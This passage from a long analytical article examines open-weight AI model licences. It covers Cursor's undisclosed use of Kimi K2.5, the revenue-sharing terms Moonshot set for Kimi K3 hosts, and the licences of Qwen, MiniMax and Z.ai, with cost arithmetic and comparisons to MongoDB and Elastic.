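The license's wording suggests that all of Cursor's revenue counts, because it refers to the revenue of the product that uses the model, and the product with a user interface is Cursor. Anysphere could argue that only revenue from Composer 2 counts, since Cursor's customers also pay to use other models. Even then, Composer 2 would pass $20 million a month if it brought in 12% of Cursor's revenue.

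The public licence, taken alone, therefore required the label. If Cursor had displayed it prominently, Fynn would not have needed to intercept any traffic. VentureBeat also doubted that Cursor had met the condition at launch.

A separate agreement could change the answer, because a rights holder can offer one customer different terms than it offers the public. Moonshot's statement shows that it approved of Cursor's use, but the companies did not publish the terms with their statements. Fireworks may already have had the right to supply Kimi without the label, or Moonshot may have decided after the discovery not to object. The House committees asked Anysphere for the terms in April.

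Cursor could not easily claim that only Fireworks had used the weights. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the model on coding tasks, while Cursor's own software adjusted the weights on a separate cluster and sent Fireworks the changes. But Moonshot, which had the right to enforce the condition, would have trouble suing over a use it had publicly called authorised.

### What Cursor added

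Cursor's researchers compared three Chinese base models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Kimi did best on a test of programming knowledge, scoring 83.2% to GLM-5's 79.2% and DeepSeek's 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model kept track of edits to a file and predicted Cursor's private code. The team chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. They ignored tests of complete coding tasks, since later training can change those results drastically.

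Cursor then trained Kimi further on a large collection of text, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model attempted each task several times, a scoring system rated the attempts, and the training software adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Attempts also scored higher for clear communication and lower for wasted effort, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

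The model also learned to summarise its own work when a task grew too long for its memory. The score for the finished task counted for each summary as well, so the model learned which details to keep.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, according to Cursor.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
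| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 improved most over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test. The tasks come from its engineers' working sessions and typically require changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. That makes CursorBench more realistic, but Cursor had also trained Composer 2 with the tools and settings the test uses. Using its own set-up, Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's.

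Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. That was 86% less than Composer 1.5 and about a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor made a faster version the default, at three times the price.

### What the existing weights saved

A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for the computing effort that Cursor avoided:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens**

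K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens and then K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, which required roughly 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 4 million hours, which would cost $8 million at $2 an hour. If that was a quarter of the computation used to train Cursor's model, Cursor's own training would have cost about $24 million at the same rates.

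The estimated $8 million is about a day and a half of sales for a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, but like DeepSeek's figure for V3, it covers only computing time. Cursor's researchers had never done even continued pretraining before Composer 2. Starting from K2.5 let them skip the stage they knew least about and concentrate on coding, where they had data from their own product.

Composer 2 also made Cursor less dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to Cursor while competing with it through their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another code editor, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. When a customer uses Composer 2, Cursor pays for computing but not for the profit of a closed model's developer. Cursor still offers closed models.

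Cursor soon began to replace Kimi as well. Robinson had written in March that Cursor would later do full pretraining. By June, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division were training a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch on over 100,000 GPUs, according to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). In April, SpaceX had obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about twice Cursor's earlier valuation of $29.3 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced. It is unclear how much Composer 2 contributed to that price, since SpaceX also acquired Cursor's customers and coding data.

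Kimi's Chinese origin gave Cursor another reason to stop using it. Anysphere told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

### What Moonshot gained

Moonshot gained publicity. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views, and other companies learned that a leading American coding product had started from Kimi. Moonshot may also have received money through Fireworks, but it mentioned no payment in its statement.

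The licence gave Moonshot no claim to Cursor's improved weights, to data from coding sessions or to a share of sales, and Cursor's customers did not become Moonshot's. A label in the editor would have shown Kimi's name to more than a million programmers a day, and such exposure was much of the purpose of the attribution condition.

Moonshot had little power to demand more. DeepSeek V3.2 had beaten Kimi on two of Cursor's three selection tests, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 were both under the plain MIT licence, which required no label. If Moonshot had asked for a high fee, Cursor could have chosen either of them instead. Moonshot did demand more with K3 in July, but from large hosting companies.

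### Detecting a base model

Fynn's method worked because Cursor had left a revealing model name in a message that users could intercept. Cursor could easily have prevented this by renaming the model.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is harder to disguise because it usually stays the same through further training. An outsider can send a service hundreds of unusual strings, such as rare Chinese words or long runs of punctuation, and compare the token counts on the bill with those from Kimi's published tokenizer. If they all match, the model is probably based on Kimi or another model with the same tokenizer. A product that charges a flat fee and reports no token counts is harder to test this way.

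Asking the model who made it is unreliable, since a model trained on another model's outputs may give that model's name. Developers can set up a better test before release by training their model to respond to a secret phrase in an unusual way. They can then try the phrase on suspected copies, although heavy retraining may erase the response.

Comparing the weights gives the strongest evidence of whether one model was built on another. Two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base. But Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so Moonshot would need Cursor's cooperation or a court order to make the comparison.

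A programmer can send Cursor any text and study the reply, but outsiders have little to test when a company uses a model only internally, for example to summarise calls for its staff. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warned in their November report that companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, which makes derivatives hard to trace.

Like Llama's 700-million-user clause, the attribution condition applies only to large businesses, which makes it easier to enforce. But attribution can hurt the product maker. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor kept quiet partly to protect its image as a research company and partly because some customers care whether a supplier is Chinese. Both concerns could matter more to Cursor than a modest fee.

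The known consequences of hiding the name were small by comparison. Cursor had to admit a mistake, and Moonshot congratulated it. The congressional inquiry that followed was about Chinese models and security, not Moonshot's licence. Whether an attribution condition is legally binding is as uncertain here as with Llama. Even if it is, it will mostly work on companies that are willing to give credit anyway.

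### Airbnb and DoorDash

The House committees also examined two companies that use open-weight models, Cursor's parent and Airbnb. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap".

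The saving on such work can be modest. Suppose each of the 250,000 daily cases is 3,000 tokens long. (This length and the prices below are invented.) The model then reads 274 billion tokens a year, which would cost about $550,000 at $2 per million tokens and $55,000 at $0.20. Saving half a million dollars matters to the team that runs the service, but it is small next to Airbnb's annual revenue of more than $10 billion.

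DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. That meant at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each family, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. One model is embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could switch most of the other uses to other models almost immediately.

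Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The committees chose these cases to illustrate a risk, so the cases are not a representative sample. Still, Cursor looks unusual beside them. Cursor used about three times as much compute on its model as Moonshot had used on the base, and it sells the result to customers under its own name. Airbnb and DoorDash use models to run services that people buy for other reasons. Their customers have little reason to ask which model wrote a summary, and DoorDash can replace most of its models before a developer could charge it much.

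## Kimi K3: asking large hosting companies for a share of revenue

Moonshot's attribution rule gave it no claim to Cursor's revenue. With Kimi K3, it sought a share of revenue from large companies that run its models and sell access to them. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, under a licence that requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot before hosting the model. Earlier Kimi models did not have this condition, according to Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to the newsletter Interconnects.

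### What the licence allows and where it stops

The first part of the licence grants broad rights on terms much like MIT's. It expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative models, and requires users to obey the law. Moonshot AI included no list of forbidden uses, no excluded countries and no ban on distillation, so most users have fewer rules to follow than under Llama's licence.

The main restriction concerns "Model as a Service". Under the licence, a company runs such a business if its customers can use or fine-tune a model through it and have "meaningful control" over what they feed in, the parameters or the data used for training. An API for programmers is the clearest example. The definition excludes finished products that use the model only within particular features, and services that relay requests to models hosted by others, as OpenRouter does.

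A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI, and the Model as a Service business need not involve K3. The company must have the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose". A cloud company over this threshold would therefore need an agreement even if it wanted K3 only for its own shopping assistant. The licence sets no price and does not oblige Moonshot to agree.

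There are two exemptions. The first covers internal use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. The second covers use of K3 through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners". Both exemptions also lift the attribution rule, which carries over from earlier Kimi models.

### A start-up, a cloud company, a bank and a product maker

Huxiu gives the example of a start-up with $19 million in annual revenue, all from selling access to models. It needs no agreement now, but it would need one if its revenue grew by 10%. It would also need one as soon as a larger company took it over, because the buyer's revenue would count.

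Crossing the threshold could cost the start-up millions of dollars. If all its revenue came from K3 and Moonshot asked for 30%, the highest share it has reportedly sought, the start-up would owe nothing on revenue of $19.9 million but about $6 million on $20.1 million. Huxiu compares the licence to that of Unreal Engine, a program for making video games that is free until a game earns a certain amount. But Unreal's owner, Epic Games, publishes its royalty rate and charges it only on revenue above that amount, so a game maker faces no such jump.

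A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells its first K3 token.

A bank of any size that runs K3 on its own machines to summarise contracts for its staff is exempt. If the bank lets K3 answer customers in its app, the use is no longer internal because the outputs reach third parties. The bank still needs no agreement unless it or an affiliate sells access to models, but it may have to display Kimi's name in the app.

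A company that builds K3 into a code editor is also outside the definition of Model as a Service, even though its users can type whatever they like. The exclusion covers "harnesses", meaning the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. If the company also sells programmers an API, it is running a Model as a Service business. It then needs an agreement for the editor as well if its revenue is above $20 million.

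The product maker can avoid these questions by buying K3 from a certified partner. It then needs neither an agreement nor a label, so it has a reason to prefer hosts that have reached an agreement with Moonshot.

### The negotiations with hosts

Moonshot had its first known agreement before it released the weights. On 20 July, Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT-services company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would share revenue with Moonshot, but did not disclose the split. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, also has a commercial agreement with Moonshot. According to Huxiu, its chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, told Reuters that the paid arrangement includes help running the model efficiently and early access to the next one. DigitalOcean is therefore paying for services as well as permission to use the model.

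Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3-related services on their clouds, according to three people familiar with the talks. Reuters reported this on 26 August 2026 in *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The three people said the talks were at an early stage. The revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token use were all unresolved.

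Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, its service for hosted models, by 21 September. 吕 (2026) reported the launch that day in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, writing that revenue sharing with overseas cloud companies had taken effect, with payments based on how much customers use the model. Alibaba's cloud business had reached a similar arrangement. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* describes the deal as the first in which a Chinese developer shares revenue with the world's three largest clouds, but it reports a launch by only one of the three, Amazon. Neither article gives a percentage, so Amazon may be paying much less than 30%.

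The clause may have delayed Amazon in offering K3. Bedrock offered Kimi K2.5 on 10 February (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026), within weeks of that model's release. K3 arrived on Bedrock eight weeks after its weights were published, though its size probably accounts for some of the delay.

Microsoft's customers could use K3 sooner through Fireworks, which has supplied it in Microsoft's model catalogue since late July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). In the catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems. Microsoft had sold an earlier model directly, and in that model's entry, *Kimi-K2.7-Code*, it promises a single licence and no dependence on third parties.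 Since Fireworks hosts K3, Microsoft probably needs no agreement of its own for the model. However, this arrangement is less convenient for customers with strict rules about where their data goes.

### What a 30% share does to a host

A host's profit on a million tokens is:

**profit = price × (1 − Moonshot's share) − running cost**

Suppose a host charges $3 per million tokens of any kind and spends $2.40 per million to run the model. K3's list price for input tokens is $3 per million, and applying it to all tokens keeps the arithmetic simple.

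| Moonshot's share | Host keeps from $3 | Host's profit | Price at which host keeps $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| 10% | $2.70 | $0.30 | $3.33 |
| 20% | $2.40 | $0.00 | $3.75 |
| 30% | $2.10 | −$0.30 | $4.29 |

At a 30% revenue share, the host loses 30 cents on every million tokens. It has to charge $3.43 to break even and $4.29 to keep the $3 it had before. The increase from $3 to $4.29 is 43% rather than 30% because Moonshot also takes its share of the increase.

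A more efficient host with costs of $1 would still make $1.10 instead of $2. A revenue share therefore takes the largest fraction of profit from hosts with low margins, which are often the ones that compete on price.

Moonshot earns 90 cents on the same million tokens without spending anything on chips. If it served them itself at a cost of $2.40, it would make only 60 cents. Moonshot also lacks the machines to serve everyone. Interconnected notes that the company had to stop accepting new customers for a time after K3's launch.

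But Moonshot competes with these hosts in selling K3, and it doesn't owe the revenue share. With costs of $2.40, it could charge $2.50 and still make a profit. A host that owed 30% could match that price at a profit only if its costs were below $1.75. DeepSeek has no such protection, and several hosts undercut its prices.

Prices at the hosting company Modal suggest that an efficient host could afford the full 30%. Modal charges Moonshot's list prices for K3. In its example of a coding session, the model reads 3 million tokens, 95% of them cached, and writes 75,000. The session costs $2.43, or about 79 cents per million tokens. After giving up 30%, a host would keep 55 cents. In the SemiAnalysis test, processing a million K3 tokens on fully busy chips cost between 12 and 49 cents, depending on how fast each user received answers. The comparison is rough, because that test may have used a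 different mix of tokens. On these figures, a host selling the slower service would still have a wide margin. One selling the fastest service would make 6 cents per million tokens with its chips always busy, and would lose money if they were idle half the time.

### How free rivals limit the charge

A host that finds Moonshot's terms too expensive can offer another model, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro or Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. Both are under the MIT licence, so the host doesn't have to pay their developers.

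Suppose customers can get a job done with one of these models for $2.50 per million tokens and would pay at most 50 cents more for K3's better work. A host can then charge no more than $3 for K3. If running it costs $2.40, Moonshot and the host have 60 cents to divide, or 20% of the price. If Moonshot demanded 30%, the host would lose money and drop K3. If a better free model comes out and customers would then pay only 20 cents extra for K3, the highest possible price falls to $2.70, which leaves 30 cents, or 11%, to divide.

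So the share of revenue Moonshot can obtain depends on how far K3 is ahead of the free models, and Moonshot has to keep producing better models to maintain that share. In April 2026, another developer, MiniMax, forbade commercial use of a new model without its permission. Two months later, it gave way to complaints and released its next model on easier terms.

Analysts cited by Reuters expect few customers to run a model as large as K3 themselves. Most businesses that want K3 will therefore have to buy access from Moonshot or a host, so Moonshot gives up little by exempting internal use.

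### Counting the tokens

Once K3 runs on Amazon's servers, only Amazon has a full record of what customers bought. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the company counting the tokens also pays the revenue share.

If a host sells a trillion tokens in a month at $3 per million, it earns $3 million and owes $900,000 at a 30% share. If it underreports its tokens by 5%, Moonshot loses $45,000 that month and could not detect the loss from its own records.

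The two sides can also disagree in good faith about what counts as revenue from K3. Their contract has to settle whether free trials count, and how to treat a customer who pays with cloud credits or has a discount on everything. Suppose a cloud company sells K3 and data storage together for $100. Moonshot receives $18 if the company attributes $60 of that to K3, but $12 if it attributes $40. Fine-tuned versions of K3 raise a similar problem, since the licence covers derivative models that a host may sell under other names.

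An independent accountant could check the host's reports against its invoices using token counts and prices, without seeing the text that customers send. This matters commercially. The Next Web expects business customers to want to know what a Chinese company can see of their prompts before they use the service. A fixed annual fee would avoid the counting, but both sides would have to guess in advance how popular the model will be.

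### Moonshot's revenue and its stock-market listing

Moonshot applied for a Hong Kong listing in early September 2026. The application was confidential, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, so Moonshot published no accounts or breakdown of income from hosts with it.

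The available figures for Moonshot's revenue come from unnamed sources and predate K3. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $200 million in April and $300 million in June. This measure projects current sales over a full year, so the June figure means about $25 million a month. The $300 million is more than twice DeepSeek's annualised revenue for the first seven months of the year.

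Investors expect far more than the June figure. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put Moonshot's valuation at $50 billion in a funding round then under way, about 167 times that figure. It also reported that Moonshot hoped to raise $3 billion by listing, while Constantin's *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026) put the amount at up to $5 billion.

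To bring in another $300 million a year, Moonshot would need hosts to sell $1 billion worth of K3 at a 30% share, or $3 billion worth at a 10% share. Huxiu concluded in August that the new licences had so far given developers a chance to negotiate but not a significant source of income. Amazon's deal came later and may have changed that.

The number of companies that have to pay also varies by country. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. In China, however, the leading independent seller of tokens, SiliconFlow, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, so Huxiu infers that the clause affects only the big platforms there, such as those of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance.

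### K3.1 Pro: a new licence and a lower price

The download page for K3.1 Pro lists the model's licence as "kimi-k3.1-pro", separate from K3's. The name alone does not show whether the terms for hosts have changed. A host with a K3 agreement also has to check whether it covers later models.

The new model also changed the economics of hosting. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 and uses as many parameters per token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so processing a token should cost about the same. But Moonshot charges a third less for it, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. Modal also cut its price by a third.

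Suppose a host has costs of $1.20 per million tokens and pays Moonshot 30% of its revenue. If the price per million tokens drops from $3 to $2, the host's profit falls from 90 cents to 20 cents, while Moonshot's income falls from 90 cents to 60 cents. Moonshot may have to accept a smaller share if it wants hosts to keep offering its models at the lower price.

### The case for the clause and the case against it

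The argument for the clause is that hosts profit from training they did not pay for. Interconnected points out that Chinese developers have earned money from their open models mainly through their own APIs, which have limited reach, while other companies collected some of the revenue. Moonshot could have kept K3 closed, but its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest. The clause lets Moonshot keep the publicity that open weights bring and still earn something when a large company sells access to the model. Researchers, small hosts and companies with internal uses pay nothing.

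Zhipu's experience weakens the claim that developers need such a clause. It raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and API use still grew by 400%, according to Huxiu, even though anyone could host its MIT-licensed models without paying it. But Moonshot has more to gain from an arrangement with other hosts, because it could not serve all the demand for its models, while Zhipu could serve its extra demand.

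The main argument against the clause is that it reduces competition in hosting. When every large host owes a share of revenue to the same company, each must charge more than it costs to run the model just to break even. That company also sells the model and decides who may compete with it. The licence gives hosts it turns down no way to appeal.

Buyers also face more uncertainty. A firm that chooses K3 to avoid depending on one supplier may find that its host has no agreement with Moonshot, or loses it. The firm cannot easily check, because these contracts are private. Interconnected argues that a contract with Moonshot also gives the US government a transaction to block, which a plain download might not.

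Most of these problems arise because the price is secret and the revenue test is broad, not because Moonshot charges hosts. A published rate on K3 revenue above $20 million would still make large hosts pay, but it would spare the growing start-up a sudden bill and let every host work out its costs in advance. Moonshot, however, could no longer charge each host the most that host is able to pay.

### What happened with MongoDB and Elastic

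MongoDB and Elastic were among the software companies that tightened their licences to restrict cloud hosts. In October 2018 MongoDB, which makes a database, adopted a licence that requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the source code of the entire service, including the software for managing and backing it up. Large cloud companies were unlikely to accept that, so in practice they had to negotiate with MongoDB or stop offering new versions.

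Amazon did neither and instead launched DocumentDB, its own database that works with many of MongoDB's tools, in January 2019. Alibaba's cloud business negotiated an agreement to sell MongoDB as a service, which it announced that October.

Elastic, which makes the search program Elasticsearch, dropped the Apache 2.0 licence in January 2021. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it further as OpenSearch. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024, but by then OpenSearch was an established competitor.

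Amazon could not respond to K3 in quite the same way. There is no earlier release of K3 under freer terms, and the older Kimi models are weaker. As with Llama, building an equivalent would take a new training run. But Amazon does not need to build anything when DeepSeek and Zhipu give away strong models. Customers can also change models more easily than databases, which may hold years of their records. Moonshot's position is therefore strong as long as K3 is clearly better than the free models, but once K3 loses that lead, Moonshot will be in a weaker position than MongoDB.

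MongoDB also earned money from its own hosted service, which grew into its largest business. Moonshot would need many more chips to do the same.

### What Apple reportedly pays for Gemini

A private licence for a closed model can be worth much more. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters, which would run on Apple's servers. The companies announced a multi-year partnership in January 2026 without confirming the price.

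That is more than three times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June. To earn as much from a 30% share, Moonshot would need hosts to sell $3.3 billion worth of K3 a year. Apple's payment may also cover engineering work and cloud services, so the two are not quite comparable. But Google has the advantage that nobody can download Gemini and offer it to Apple for less. Moonshot gave up that advantage when it published K3.

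The K3 licence might not require Apple to pay. If Apple put K3 into Siri, it would be using the model in a finished product, not offering Model as a Service. Moonshot could argue that Apple already runs a Model as a Service business, because it lets app developers send prompts to the language model on its devices. If that argument failed, Apple would need no agreement with Moonshot and would only have to display the name "Kimi K3".

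## Qwen: open small models, restricted large ones

Moonshot sells little besides its models, while Alibaba also sells cloud computing and office software and runs some of China's largest shopping sites. Alibaba can afford to give away a Qwen model that brings customers to those businesses, but it has more to lose than Moonshot if a model helps competitors of those businesses. In the second half of 2026, it offered Qwen models under four sets of terms.

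According to Huxiu, companies with more than 100 million monthly users had to apply for permission to use the first Qwen weights in 2023. Alibaba later put many models under Apache 2.0 to attract developers, and has now partly reversed that policy.

### The terms from August to November 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August under Apache 2.0, eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) reported. Under that licence, any company may sell access to the model or build it into a product, even one that competes with Alibaba's. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open-weight models, says a four-bit copy needs 17 to 19 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a good graphics card or a Mac with 24 gigabytes.

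Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Unsloth puts the uncompressed files at 4.9 terabytes. Alibaba launched the model on 3 August and published the weights within two weeks, under its own licence. A company that sells Model as a Service or makes an "AI Work Assistant" needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt. Vercel tells its customers only about the rule for model providers, so a software company that relied on that summary could miss the rule for work assistants.

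Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* reported before the release that Alibaba planned to ask large commercial users for a share of revenue. Alibaba's cloud business hosts K3 under a similar arrangement with Moonshot, so Alibaba would both pay and charge for open weights.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next followed on 26 August as an experimental preview of the next generation's design. Its licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, restricts the same two kinds of business, but regardless of their revenue. Even a two-person start-up that sells a coding assistant therefore needs permission to use the model commercially. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the same thresholds Moonshot set for Kimi K2.5, must also display the model's name. One user asked on the model's download page why it was not under Apache 2.0.

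On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. The company had not published the weights of any Max model before Qwen3.8-Max, so this was a return to its usual practice, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba will publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later.

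Alibaba cut the input price of its closed model, Qwen4-Max, to $1.50 per million tokens, from $2 for its predecessor. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell by 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba still has to compete on price with other companies' open and closed models, because Qwen4-Max ranked first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published.

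### Why give away one version and sell another

Economists call this versioning. A seller offers several versions of a product so that customers with modest needs choose a cheap or free one and the rest pay more for a better one. This works only if the free version lacks something that paying customers want.

With Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba held back features as well as rights. Qwen's model card describes the downloadable version as text-only, with reasoning that users cannot turn off. The version on Alibaba's cloud also accepts images, can answer without reasoning, has built-in tools and handles up to a million tokens by default, about four times the downloadable version's default. A host that runs the published weights therefore sells a more limited product than Alibaba does, whatever its licence allows. The free 27-billion-parameter model accepts images and lets users turn reasoning off, so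 Alibaba probably left these features out of the larger download for commercial reasons.

An example with invented figures shows why the small model can be free while the large one is restricted. Suppose publishing a small model brings Alibaba 2,000 new cloud customers, each worth $1,000 a year in profit, but costs it $500,000 a year in profit from selling access to that model. Alibaba gains $1.5 million a year. Publishing the flagship might attract the same number of customers but let rival clouds take $10 million a year of Alibaba's profit. Alibaba would lose $8 million a year unless licence fees from those clouds covered the loss.

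eWeek describes the 27-billion-parameter model as an entry point. Small firms build on it, grow, need the larger model and then reach the $50 million threshold, so that any "truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll". That overstates the reach of the licence. An airline with $5 billion in revenue can run Qwen3.8-Max for its staff, or in its booking app, without an agreement, because it neither sells access to models nor makes a work assistant. It pays Alibaba only if it prefers to use Alibaba's computers.

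### Which assistants need permission

The Flash-Next licence defines an AI work assistant as an "independent AI-powered product primarily designed for AI-assisted coding or office productivity", and gives two Alibaba products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. Alibaba formed QwenWork from three earlier workplace tools and announced it on the same day as Qwen3.8-Max, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that QwenWork was at first a free trial in China and a paid subscription in the United States.

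Under the clause in the Qwen3.8-Max licence, Cursor's maker would need an agreement because its revenue is far above $50 million. It could still use the 27-billion-parameter model freely. Moonshot's K3 licence lets a company build a code editor without an agreement if it does not also sell access to models.

The licence exempts most other products, including single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for other fields such as shopping or maps, and assistants built into products with a different main purpose. Airbnb, which already uses Qwen for customer support, could move that service to Flash-Next without a separate licence, though it would have to display the model's name because of its revenue.

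Some products are hard to classify, such as a note-taking program that adds an assistant for drafting memos. The exemption for features applies only if the program's main purpose is not "AI-assisted coding or office productivity". If "AI-assisted" describes both coding and office productivity, the program is exempt, since people use it mainly to write their own notes. If it describes only coding, the program is an office product and loses the exemption, although its maker could still argue that a feature is not an "independent" product. A contract-drafting tool could count as legal work or office work. Companies in doubt have to ask Alibaba, which may be a competitor, or choose another model.

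As with K3, the exemption for internal use ends when the model's outputs reach a third party. If engineers at a cloud company write software with Flash-Next and the company sells that software, the code is arguably an output, and the company may need a licence. A carmaker could do the same without a licence, as long as neither it nor its affiliates are in either restricted business.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

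MiniMax released its M1 model under Apache 2.0, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. M2.7, from April 2026, required permission for any commercial use, and its successor, M3, had more permissive terms.

Under MiniMax's licence for M3, a company whose products use the model commercially must display "Built with MiniMax M3", though it can do so in a blog post or on a documentation page. If those products earn $20 million a year or less, the company must also notify MiniMax once by email. If they earn more, it needs written authorisation. The licence also forbids military use.

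Users on Hugging Face thanked MiniMax for listening to complaints about M2.7, but one objected, with some reason, that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. The M3 licence grants rights "for non-commercial purposes" and then sets conditions for commercial use in "your products or services". A bank that uses M3 only to summarise contracts for its staff is seeking a commercial advantage but has no product that contains the model, so it is unclear whether the bank has permission. The Kimi and Qwen licences avoid this problem by expressly exempting internal use.

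Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, has used the MIT licence for its main models since GLM-4.5. It made an exception for GLM-5.3, whose weights it published on 25 August. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, describes the licence as almost identical to MIT except for one condition. Hosts whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion must pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The analysis mentions no fee.

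Z.ai has a reason for such a review. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws developed faster than expected, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights because of the risk. But the condition does little to stop attackers, who can download the model or use a smaller host. It makes more sense as a check on the few companies that could offer the model to the most customers. It also gives Z.ai leverage over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because the licence sets no standard that would guarantee them approval. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size, is available under the standard MIT licence.

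The table compares these terms with those for Kimi K3.

| Model | Threshold | Revenue that counts | Who is affected | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash | None | None | Nobody | Only the usual notices |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $50 million in any 12 months | All revenue of the company and its affiliates | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants | Separate licence |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | None | None | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants of any size | Separate licence |
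| MiniMax M2.7 | None | None | All commercial users | Written authorisation |
| MiniMax M3 | $20 million a year | Revenue of the products that use the model | All kinds of commercial product | Written authorisation, or a notice below the threshold |
| GLM-5.3 | $10 billion in any 12 months | All revenue of the company and its affiliates | Hosts | Security review |
| Kimi K3 | $20 million in any 12 months | All revenue of the company and its affiliates | Hosts | Separate agreement |

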